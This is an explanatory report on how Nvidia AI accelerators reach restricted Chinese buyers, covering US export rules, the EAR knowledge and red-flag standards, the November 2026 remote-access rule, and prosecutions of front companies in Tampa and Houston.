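# Chipmakers' responsibility for AI accelerators diverted to restricted buyers

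## How AI accelerators reach their buyers, and which sales are restricted

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run artificial-intelligence models. It does many simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does fewer, more varied ones in quick succession. People in the industry also call it a chip, or a GPU (graphics processing unit) because the design began in video games. Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, dominates the market, and AMD is its nearest American rival.

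Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to send the most powerful accelerators to China. Chinese buyers have obtained them without one, usually inside servers that a company in a third country bought first. Diversion means moving a controlled product to a buyer, place or use that the authorities have not approved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026). Huang blamed a complicated supply chain ("Along the path, there are sources of leakages") and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

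Whether Nvidia should have stopped the diversion depends on what a chipmaker can see and do from its place in the supply chain. To stop a diversion, a company needs to know where the goods are going, be able to hold them back, and have some reason to do so. It is not obvious that any one company meets all three conditions.

### From the foundry to the final user

Take an H200, a powerful Nvidia accelerator from 2024, that ends up in a data centre in Malaysia.

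Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends its design to a foundry, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the processor and joins it to its memory, sometimes with outside packaging firms. The foundry knows that Nvidia ordered the chip and has no reason to know more. Its own export risk is that a customer who brings in a design may be a front for a Chinese company. To address that risk, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, set out checking procedures for foundries and packaging firms in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

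Nvidia buys the finished chips but usually owns them only briefly. Before a customer can use an accelerator, it needs a circuit board, ordinary processors, networking, power and cooling, and it normally works in a group, typically eight to a server. So Nvidia sells the chips, already mounted on boards, to server makers such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, or to Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta. Ownership passes to the server maker, which builds the machine and finds a buyer if it doesn't already have one. This suits both sides, because the server maker has the sales force, installers and repair contracts, and Nvidia deals with a manageable number of large accounts instead of thousands of small ones. It also means that, for many machines, Nvidia never meets the company that will use them.

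In its annual reports, Nvidia distinguishes between direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, and indirect customers, which buy its products through them. Direct customers are largely server makers, distributors and system integrators. Cloud companies are among the indirect customers, though some customers buy from Nvidia and then hire a manufacturer to finish the build.

A chipmaker can know who its buyers are even when it sells to them indirectly. The biggest cloud companies discuss volumes and delivery dates with Nvidia even if another company invoices them, because accelerators are scarce. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) attributes the shortage to limited manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory, at a time when five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in a single year. When supply is this short, a chipmaker can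 choose among its buyers.

Nvidia also certifies smaller cloud companies, so it can know a firm that buys its chips from other sellers. One such firm was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) recounts that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving accelerators from other Nvidia customers. Huang's position, as McGuire summarises it, is that Nvidia cannot answer for the companies its customers sell to.

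The server maker knows who pays and where the servers are shipped. That may be enough if the buyer will run them itself. If the buyer is a distributor or reseller, the server maker has to rely on an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and where, which buyers can forge. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes a case in which US prosecutors accuse three men of faking certificates and inventing buyers in Thailand. One of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, or about $227,000 a server. Prosecutors say the order collapsed because of one company's compliance controls. If so, a seller's own checks can stop a sale even when the certificate is false, so sellers can do more than ask for a certificate.

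In the Malaysian case, the last owner is a neocloud, a young company that mainly rents out accelerators. It owns the servers or leases them from a lender, has physical access to them, and holds the users' accounts. The final user, such as a laboratory training a language model, may never own a chip. Only the neocloud deals with both the hardware and the user. Companies further up the supply chain rely on what the next company down told them.

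Export paperwork follows the route of the goods rather than the payments. When a server leaves the United States, the American seller or its freight agent normally files an electronic declaration with the authorities, naming the recipient abroad, and the exporter applies to BIS if the shipment needs a licence. But much of the world's server assembly happens in Asia. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia generates customs papers in those two countries but no American declaration. US law still applies to it, because the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. For advanced chips, that claim now covers every destination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the Malaysian owner later ships the server to Shenzhen, this is legally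 a reexport, and the duty to apply for a licence falls on whoever ships it, who in this case is the smuggler.

So the American government may have no document of its own for the most important leg of the journey, and must depend on other countries' customs services. Singapore confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, according to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

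### What the United States restricts, and for whom

The controls began on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the first rule covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them, so a chip remains controlled when it is installed in a server. The stated aim was to keep China from using the chips for weapons development, intelligence gathering and surveillance.

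Which chips count depends mainly on a score called total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bit length)

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of around 36,000. The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed but had slower links, and sold them to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, and both chips fell under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. In April 2025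 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too.

A buyer can be restricted by location, headquarters or name. Any shipment to China, including Hong Kong, needs a licence, whoever receives it. The headquarters test, in force since 17 November 2023, covers companies whose head office, or whose ultimate parent's head office, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary is therefore a restricted buyer even in Malaysia. Buyers restricted by name are on the Entity List, the US government's register of companies and institutions that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

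For about a year, some exporters doubted that the headquarters test was still in force. The Biden administration had made it part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued in January 2025. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule from May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, BIS confirmed that the headquarters requirement had applied all along to every destination outside the United States.

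Because of that last phrase, McGuire points out, a seller needs no licence to supply a Chinese-owned company inside the United States. McGuire gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres had been a primary supplier to Megaspeed.

US policy towards China has loosened for some chips. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it reviews applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips such as the H20 case by case. Under the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships for use in the United States,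 and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. BIS explained in its *News and Updates* that an independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product before export. The Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, remain off limits.

In early December 2026, a company in China may lawfully buy an H200 or a weaker chip under a US licence, but it would have trouble finding one. China's government runs its own permit system, and the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, did not arrive until August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter, then stopped selling them. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports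 that on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecasts included no further licensed Hopper sales to China.

### Smuggling, renting and buying abroad

Public argument about "Chinese access to Nvidia chips" tends to run together three activities that the law treats differently.

Smugglers ship controlled servers into China without a licence, typically after telling the seller that the servers would stay in Thailand or Malaysia. Such shipments have been illegal since the controls began.

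Companies can rent accelerators without moving them. A company in Shanghai, for example, can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia and train its model there over the internet. For most of the period since 2022, the controls did not cover this because they governed the shipment of goods. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole that let Chinese firms remotely use chips they could not buy. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence for large-scale arrangements of this kind. In that rule, BIS also took a position on the legal status of earlier arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions contestable. It would therefore be wrong to describe all past remote access as smuggling, though some of it may have been unlawful.

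In the remaining case, a Chinese-owned company buys accelerators and installs them outside China. This is legal only with a licence, because the headquarters test applies wherever the servers are. Quartz (2026) reported that the May guidance was prompted by the question of whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been acquiring Blackwell chips through their subsidiaries. ByteDance and Tencent each have US permission for what James understands to be up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

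One data centre company can raise all three issues. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies, US officials suspect it of sending hardware to China, and investigators want to know whether it has always been a Chinese company using a Singapore address. Huang has told members of Congress that, as far as he knew, it diverted nothing improperly. Each issue calls for a different check. Inspectors can catch smuggling by establishing where the servers are. Renting shows up only in the cloud company's customer accounts. Detecting a disguised purchase requires investigating who owns the buyer and where its money came from, ideally before the sale.

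### Who could stop it

The chipmaker has the most obvious power, since every accelerator starts with it and it can refuse to supply a server maker that sells carelessly. It can also withhold support after the sale. An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that the company gives no service or support to diverted systems, and that diversion is therefore "a recipe for failure". But the trade continues, which suggests that plenty of buyers manage without the support or get it from somebody else. The chipmaker often lacks information, at least of the routine kind that arrives with an order. Much of the dispute over Nvidia is about how much more it could find out by asking.

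Server makers and resellers know more about the buyer than chipmakers do, but they have less control over the market because a customer refused by one can try another. Neoclouds know the most about the buyer, but they may also be the ones diverting the accelerators.

Companies along the whole chain have poor incentives to check their buyers. Each earns money when the sale goes through and bears the cost of any check that might block it, while others suffer the harm if the chips end up in a Chinese military laboratory. The controls have also made the chips scarcer in China, which has raised what people there will pay. "The money is just too good," Greg Thomas, who runs a firm that monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut. But fear of punishment and disgrace also gives companies a reason to check. Nvidia has lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its peak in October 2026, though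 it is hard to say how much of that comes from the Megaspeed affair.

Governments can refuse licences, search cargo and arrest people, but they have other aims besides making the controls work. Malaysia is investigating whether chips have left the country improperly, and it also welcomes investment in data centres. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia exports to Megaspeed. AP reported that Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

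## What export law demands of a chipmaker

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under *Part 736* of the EAR, which contains the main prohibitions, a company may trade without a licence unless some provision requires one. A chipmaker that sells accelerators to a server maker in Taiwan normally doesn't need a licence. If a smuggler later takes the finished servers to Shenzhen, the smuggler has broken the law by reexporting them. The chipmaker's own liability depends mostly on what it knew when it sold the accelerators.

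### Shipping without a licence, and selling with knowledge

Part 736 has ten general prohibitions, and three of them matter most for diverted chips. General Prohibition One bans sending a controlled item to a country for which BIS requires a licence without first getting one. The ban applies regardless of state of mind, so a company that ships an H200 to Shanghai without a licence has violated it even if a clerk mistook the chip for a weaker model.

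General Prohibition Five bans "knowingly" supplying a buyer or use that the regulations restrict. The headquarters test falls under this prohibition because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the test in 2023 as a control on end users. If a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary fooled a server maker with fake ownership records, the server maker would not have knowingly supplied a restricted buyer, so BIS would struggle to penalise it under this prohibition, even in a civil case.

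General Prohibition Ten reaches furthest up the supply chain. It bars anyone from selling, financing, storing, transporting or servicing an item while knowing that someone has violated the regulations with it or is about to. BIS applies it to companies other than the exporter, including banks. BIS (2024) guidance recommends that lenders give heavy weight to a customer's presence on a restricted-party list. The law firm Davis Polk notes that BIS can impute knowledge to a bank that finances a deal despite red flags, meaning facts that suggest the goods may be headed for a forbidden buyer, place or use. A chipmaker that sells boards to a server maker is at least as close to the goods as the server maker's bank.

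BIS's *Part 764*, on enforcement, repeats the substance of Prohibition Ten and adds that no one may cause, aid, abet, induce or permit a violation by someone else. That clause doesn't mention knowledge, so BIS could argue that it covers a company that contributed to a violation unwittingly. The argument is plausible against a freight agent who causes an unlicensed export by filing the wrong form, but much weaker against a chipmaker that only made a lawful sale two transactions earlier. "Aid" and "abet" also ordinarily imply that the helper knew what was going on. In practice, a case against a chipmaker would probably require proof of knowledge.

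BIS's *Part 772* defines knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a "high probability" that something is so or will happen. BIS may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, summarises the test as "What did you really think was happening?" It reports that the same wording has been in the US statute on foreign bribery since 1988, where it applies to companies that pay bribes through agents, and in the EAR since 1996.

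A company has knowledge if it learned the facts and ignored them, or if it deliberately avoided learning them. A company that was merely careless and never came across anything suspicious generally does not have knowledge. BIS has never put a percentage on "high probability", but the term must mean much more than a vague suspicion.

### Civil and criminal penalties

BIS can impose a civil penalty for a violation of General Prohibition One without showing that the exporter knew anything was wrong. A federal appeals court accepted this strict liability standard in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under the statute that preceded the current one. But Prohibitions Five and Ten apply only to knowing conduct, so BIS must prove knowledge under them even in civil cases.

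How strict liability applies to a server maker whose buyer lied about the destination is less clear. Part 736 refers to the country of *ultimate* destination, so BIS could argue that servers always meant for Shenzhen were an export to China, whatever the paperwork said. The server maker would reply that it made a lawful export to Malaysia and that the buyer then made a separate, unlawful reexport. That reply is stronger if the buyer took delivery in Malaysia than if the crates only changed planes there.

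The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by 2025, but AI servers are expensive enough that twice the transaction value sets the cap. Prosecutors in the Thai case described a $170 million order, and the cap for an order of that size would be $340 million.

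BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, and the Defense Department can suspend it from government contracts. A full denial order would nearly shut down a chipmaker that has its chips made in Taiwan and sells them worldwide. That threat may be too drastic to be believable, although BIS can write narrower orders. BIS has usually settled with large manufacturers for money, including $300 million from the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023.

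An export violation is a crime only if it is wilful. Courts usually take this to mean that defendants knew their conduct was unlawful, though they need not have known which regulation they were breaking. The maximum penalty under Part 764 is a $1 million fine for each violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. A general sentencing statute lets courts exceed the $1 million and impose a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime.

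The difference between knowledge and wilfulness matters for sales made between May 2025 and May 2026, when there was doubt about whether the headquarters test still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats that doubt as a real ambiguity. A seller might have known that its Malaysian customer had a Chinese parent but sincerely believed the test had lapsed. BIS could fine that seller, because knowing about the parent counts as knowledge under the EAR, but a prosecutor would have a hard time proving that the seller acted wilfully.

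### Red flags and the duty to ask

BIS explains how companies should behave under the knowledge standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, Supplement No. 3 to Part 732. If there are no red flags, a seller may rely on what the customer tells it and need not "go behind" those statements, unless another provision expressly requires it to.

When a seller receives information that raises a red flag, it must ask about the end use, end user and destination, then reassess all the information it has, including the answers. It may sell if the answers explain the flag. Otherwise, it should refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application. If it sells anyway, BIS may treat it as having had knowledge.

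The guidance has 29 red flags. Many are old and general, such as a customer with little business background, a buyer who offers cash for something very expensive or turns down routine installation, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. One of the newer flags, which closely fits the server trade, is an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, as when a distributor orders equipment it would never run itself. BIS adds that sellers of advanced computing items would typically know who the user is and must resolve the uncertainty before going ahead.

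A server maker will find it hard to get round that. The flag is harder to apply to a chipmaker, because its direct customers are mostly companies that will never use the goods. Taken literally, it would apply to nearly every board Nvidia sells. A more workable reading is that it applies when the chipmaker would normally have learned the user's name by that stage and has not. This reading would constrain sales to the largest data centres, whose owners negotiate delivery dates with Nvidia, but would do little about a reseller's order for 20 servers.

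BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind". A firm may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods are going, and a policy of avoiding bad news usually makes the penalty worse. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. If a regional sales manager has toured a customer's empty building, the company cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody told the compliance department. This limits the legal advantage of selling through intermediaries. A chipmaker may know less about the users when it sells through server makers, but it is not allowed to block information that would otherwise reach it.

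The guidance opens by stating that it does not change or interpret the EAR. Ignoring it is therefore not a violation in itself, though doing so is good evidence of knowledge. Following it does not guarantee protection either. BIS (2004) proposed a safe harbour that would have incorporated the red flags and deleted the opening statement, but the safe harbour was never adopted and the statement remains.

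BIS applied this approach to accelerators on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* lists warning signs particular to the trade, such as a customer that had bought no advanced chips before the controls of October 2022, or a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling for the servers it has ordered. It also recommends finding out when a new customer was founded and who owns it. The guidance created no new offence, but a seller will now have more trouble claiming that it noticed nothing odd about a front company that fits BIS's description.

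In a companion policy statement on remote use, BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew that the company would train AI models for Chinese-headquartered customers and that the models would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial renting.

### A licence duty for one company

BIS can also notify a single company by letter that certain exports need a licence because the risk of misuse or diversion is too high. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect when the letter arrives, without any public rulemaking, and binds only the recipient.

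Nvidia has had several such notices. In August 2022, about six weeks before the general rules came out, it told investors that the government had just imposed a licence requirement on exports of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. The government also used a notice to impose the H20 requirement in April 2025.

Once BIS sends a chipmaker a letter, there is little left to dispute about what the company knew regarding the exports it covers. A letter can apply to a customer or a type of chip, so BIS could stop a chipmaker from supplying a suspect neocloud without first proving that the neocloud had done anything wrong. This power gives the government some of the responsibility. Officials may have intelligence about a buyer that no company could collect, and if they don't share it, the chipmaker has only its own information to go on. But a company that has knowledge from another source can't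 use the lack of a letter as an excuse.

### The rule of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a single rule containing two new licence requirements. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), went on public display on 16 November and took effect on publication on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

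A chipmaker now needs a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. No licence is needed if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the seller files certain reports. A chipmaker that files them can therefore supply an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but still needs one to supply a Malaysian competitor.

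Because this requirement depends on the destination, it falls under General Prohibition One, which imposes strict liability. Until 18 November, a server maker deceived by a secretly Chinese-owned neocloud in Malaysia could argue that it had not known about the ownership. Now it violates the rules if it ships without a licence, whatever it knew, unless the buyer really is American.

The other requirement concerns remote access, and it applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A company needs a licence to supply chips if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to customers caught by the headquarters test, in practice mostly Chinese companies. As Morrison Foerster explain, the supplier's knowledge at the time of the transaction is what counts, and "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Using the earlier figures for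 TPP per chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

The threshold is about 95 servers with eight H200s each, or 42 with B200s. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that are networked to work as one. It seems a Chinese customer could still rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and how BIS adds up capacity.

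BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users of shops and social media. It will judge other applications case by case.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. The new rule partly keeps this view. BIS still regulates the movement of the hardware, but now based on who will log in to it.

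The duties under the rule fall on the company that ships the goods at each stage of the supply chain. A chipmaker needs a licence for its own shipments, for example when it sells boards or complete systems to a cloud company in Singapore. BIS kept a licence exception for manufacturing, which eases deliveries to assembly plants. If the chipmaker delivers boards to a server maker in Taiwan and the server maker ships finished servers to Malaysia, the server maker must either apply for the licence or establish that the buyer is American and file the reports. The chip remains controlled inside a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value.

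After delivery, the duty to get a licence moves to the data centre's owner or operator. For example, a data centre that opens with only Malaysian tenants would need a licence to rent 1,000 H200s to a company from Hangzhou two years later. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It makes sense to give the operator this duty, since nobody else can see the customer accounts.

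In the rule's summary, BIS also states that data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, as part of complying with the remote-access control. (The rule also narrows the ways in which foundries can clear chips from certain designers.) If this is a free-standing duty, a chip exporter can no longer rely on the absence of red flags, because the old guidance makes an exception for express requirements. But the licence requirement itself still depends on knowledge, so it would be hard to charge a company that checked nothing but happened to sell to an innocent buyer. The more likely effect is that, if the chips reach a restricted buyer, BIS can cite the checks the seller skipped as evidence of wilful avoidance of the facts.

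### An order from a new Malaysian neocloud

Suppose it is October 2026, before the new rule, and a chipmaker sells boards to a server maker in Taiwan. A one-year-old neocloud in Johor, Malaysia, has ordered 125 servers from that company, with 1,000 H200s in all.

If the chipmaker has heard nothing about the neocloud, it has no knowledge of any violation and no red flag to follow up. It also does not have to ask the server maker for a list of customers.

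Suppose the server maker now tells the chipmaker about the order, perhaps to get an earlier delivery date. A one-year-old company has little business background, which is a red flag, so the chipmaker has to ask about it. Nearly all neoclouds are young, though, so a bank loan and a few signed contracts with plausible tenants would be a good enough explanation for the sale to proceed.

Then one of the chipmaker's engineers learns that the neocloud has no data centre. The servers would draw more than a megawatt, and the delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder. There may still be an innocent explanation, since many cloud companies rent data centre space, and the neocloud could show a lease for a hall with enough power. If it can't, the chipmaker knows that the servers probably won't run where the buyer says they will. It does not yet know that they are going to a restricted buyer, because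 the neocloud might be a speculator planning to resell them in Japan. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this amounts to a high probability of a violation, and BIS would cite the high prices that smuggled servers fetch in China as evidence that it does. A prudent company would hold the order at this point.

Next, a lender tells the chipmaker that the neocloud's money and two of its directors come from a company in Beijing. If that company is the neocloud's ultimate parent, the delivery is unlawful without a licence even if the servers never leave Johor. The chipmaker therefore has to find out whether the Beijing company is a parent, a minority investor or just a customer. If its files already contain a share register showing a Beijing parent, it has actual knowledge and needs no further analysis, but if it has only the lender's remark, it has another red flag and must ask. Under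 one of the 29 flags, a seller that knows of an owner on the Entity List would also have to determine the size of the stake, but BIS had suspended that provision until 9 November 2026.

Finally, the chipmaker asks to see the site and the ownership papers, and the neocloud refuses both. The refusal leaves the missing building and the money from Beijing unexplained. It would prove little on its own, since companies have trade secrets and nothing in the "Know Your Customer" guidance obliges a buyer to admit a supplier's staff. If the chipmaker now releases boards for this order, it very likely has knowledge in the legal sense, because it is aware of a high probability of a violation, and BIS can infer that awareness from its decision to disregard what it had learned. The sale would then break General Prohibition Ten, even though the chipmaker itself exports nothing to Malaysia. If internal messages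 showed that staff understood the deal to be illegal, prosecutors could also allege wilfulness.

BIS would still have difficulty applying Prohibition Ten to the chipmaker, because the rule concerns particular items and server makers buy boards in bulk for many customers. Unless the chipmaker had set these boards aside for the Johor order, it could answer that it sold ordinary stock to a reputable manufacturer, which then chose where to send it. That answer gets weaker the more closely a chipmaker manages who receives its scarce products.

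If the same order were placed in December 2026, the chipmaker could acquire knowledge of a violation much more easily. The server maker would need a licence because the buyer is in Malaysia and is not American. Without one, the shipment would be unlawful whether or not anyone had discovered the Beijing parent. If the chipmaker knows that the boards are going to this customer and that the server maker has no licence, it knows that a violation is about to occur. It could therefore ask the server maker whether it has a licence instead of conducting a long investigation into ownership.

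### After a lawful sale

Suppose instead that nothing looked wrong at the time of the sale, but the neocloud turned inspectors away six months after the servers arrived. The refusal does not make the sale unlawful. The EAR impose no general duty on a company to track a product it has lawfully sold. A chipmaker does not have to check that its accelerators are still in Johor, build a means of locating them, or recover them if they are gone.

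Under Part 764, a person who learns of a violation "may" notify BIS, and the regulations state that this is not a reporting requirement, although bills in Congress would create one. A chipmaker that discovers a customer's smuggling therefore has no legal duty to speak unless the discovery contradicts a statement it made to the government. It must then correct the statement promptly, because the regulations treat such statements as continuing in effect. If the chipmaker itself committed a violation, disclosing it voluntarily reduces the penalty, and a deliberate decision to conceal a significant violation increases it.

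Once the chipmaker knows that particular servers have gone to Shenzhen, Prohibition Ten bars it from servicing them, which includes repairing them and supplying parts. It is less clear whether offering a driver for public download counts as servicing a diverted machine. The discovery is also a red flag for every later order from the same buyer or from a new company with the same directors.

BIS can impose follow-up duties through licence conditions, and breaking a condition violates General Prohibition Nine. When most sales to Malaysia needed no licence, BIS could not attach conditions to them. Since 19 November, every sale there to a non-American buyer has needed a licence, and BIS could make site visits or regular confirmation of location a condition of approval. If the server maker applies for the licence, those conditions would bind only the server maker, unless BIS also named the chipmaker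 in the licence.

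## Prosecutions of front companies and resellers

Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia in any of the American diversion cases. Most of the defendants are outsiders who bought Nvidia hardware from another company and allegedly sent it on. Three others had ties to the server maker Super Micro, and one of them, a contractor, has pleaded guilty (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). In the published accounts of the cases below, the alleged smuggler always buys from a company other than Nvidia. The cases differ mainly in how far down the supply chain the first lie is told.

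### Front companies in Tampa and Houston

Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a property deal. They allegedly used it to buy Nvidia accelerators and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists four exports. Two allegedly took 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 H200s. Prosecutors say the group received $3.89 million by wire from China to fund the scheme.

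Janford's supplier was a genuine distributor, Brian Raymond's company Bitworks in Huntsville, Alabama. Fortune (2025) reported that Bitworks sold hardware from Nvidia, AMD and others, and that the indictment describes it as licensed to sell Nvidia's accelerators. OODA Loop reported that Bitworks acquired the hardware it sold to Janford lawfully, through official channels. Agents arrested Raymond, Ho, Li and a fourth man, Jing Chen, in November 2025. Prosecutors charged all four with smuggling and with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act and to launder money.

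Greg Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, asked what Janford, a realty company, was doing "sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand", according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Anyone selling to Janford should have asked the same question, but prosecutors say the man who sold to it was part of the conspiracy. To whoever sold to Bitworks, the order would have looked normal because Bitworks was an AI hardware distributor. The volume probably didn't look odd either, since the 400 A100s would fill only 50 servers of the usual size.

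The seller in the Houston case was one of the world's largest server makers, and nobody has accused it of taking part in the smuggling. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes the local US attorney, who told a news conference that Hao Global was "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources".

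That shell company bought its accelerators from Lenovo. The Wire China, working from court filings, reports that Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000. Hsu's first order, in October 2024, was for 60 baseboards (boards that connect up to eight accelerators) at $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, and they travelled through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong.

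The next order was for 300 baseboards with 2,400 accelerators, at $55.6 million, or about $23,000 per accelerator. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user. A Hong Kong logistics company wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hao Global paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. A bank could have noticed the matching sums, but Lenovo saw only the payment from Hao Global.

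BIS agents detained the first instalment of that order in Atlanta in February 2025. Hsu then switched to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export paperwork described the goods as ordinary computer parts. According to The Wire China, the relabelled boards included shipments from Lenovo, so Lenovo seems to have kept supplying Hao Global after the government stopped a delivery. It is unclear whether Lenovo knew about the detention. Investigators sometimes have good reason not to tell a seller, since a cancelled order would warn the suspects, but the seller then continues to supply them.

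The $160 million covers everything Hao Global bought or tried to buy. The company paid about $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that roughly $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to the local outlet Covering Katy. Quoting $160 million as the value smuggled therefore overstates it about threefold.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing hearing set for February 2026. Two other men have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle. He allegedly directed the relabelling. They charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Yuan allegedly organised people to inspect the goods for the Hong Kong buyer and discussed giving the authorities a false story.

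Their trial was due to begin on 15 June 2026. President Trump complicated the case on the day prosecutors announced it by saying that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Defence lawyers argued that records of his deliberations might help prove their client innocent. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the government to hand over non-public White House material, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that Hoyt dropped the demand on 15 June and delayed the trial. Prosecutors answer that nobody had licensed these exports when they took place. That seems legally right, though a jury may find it odd to convict people for selling chips that the president later allowed Nvidia to sell.

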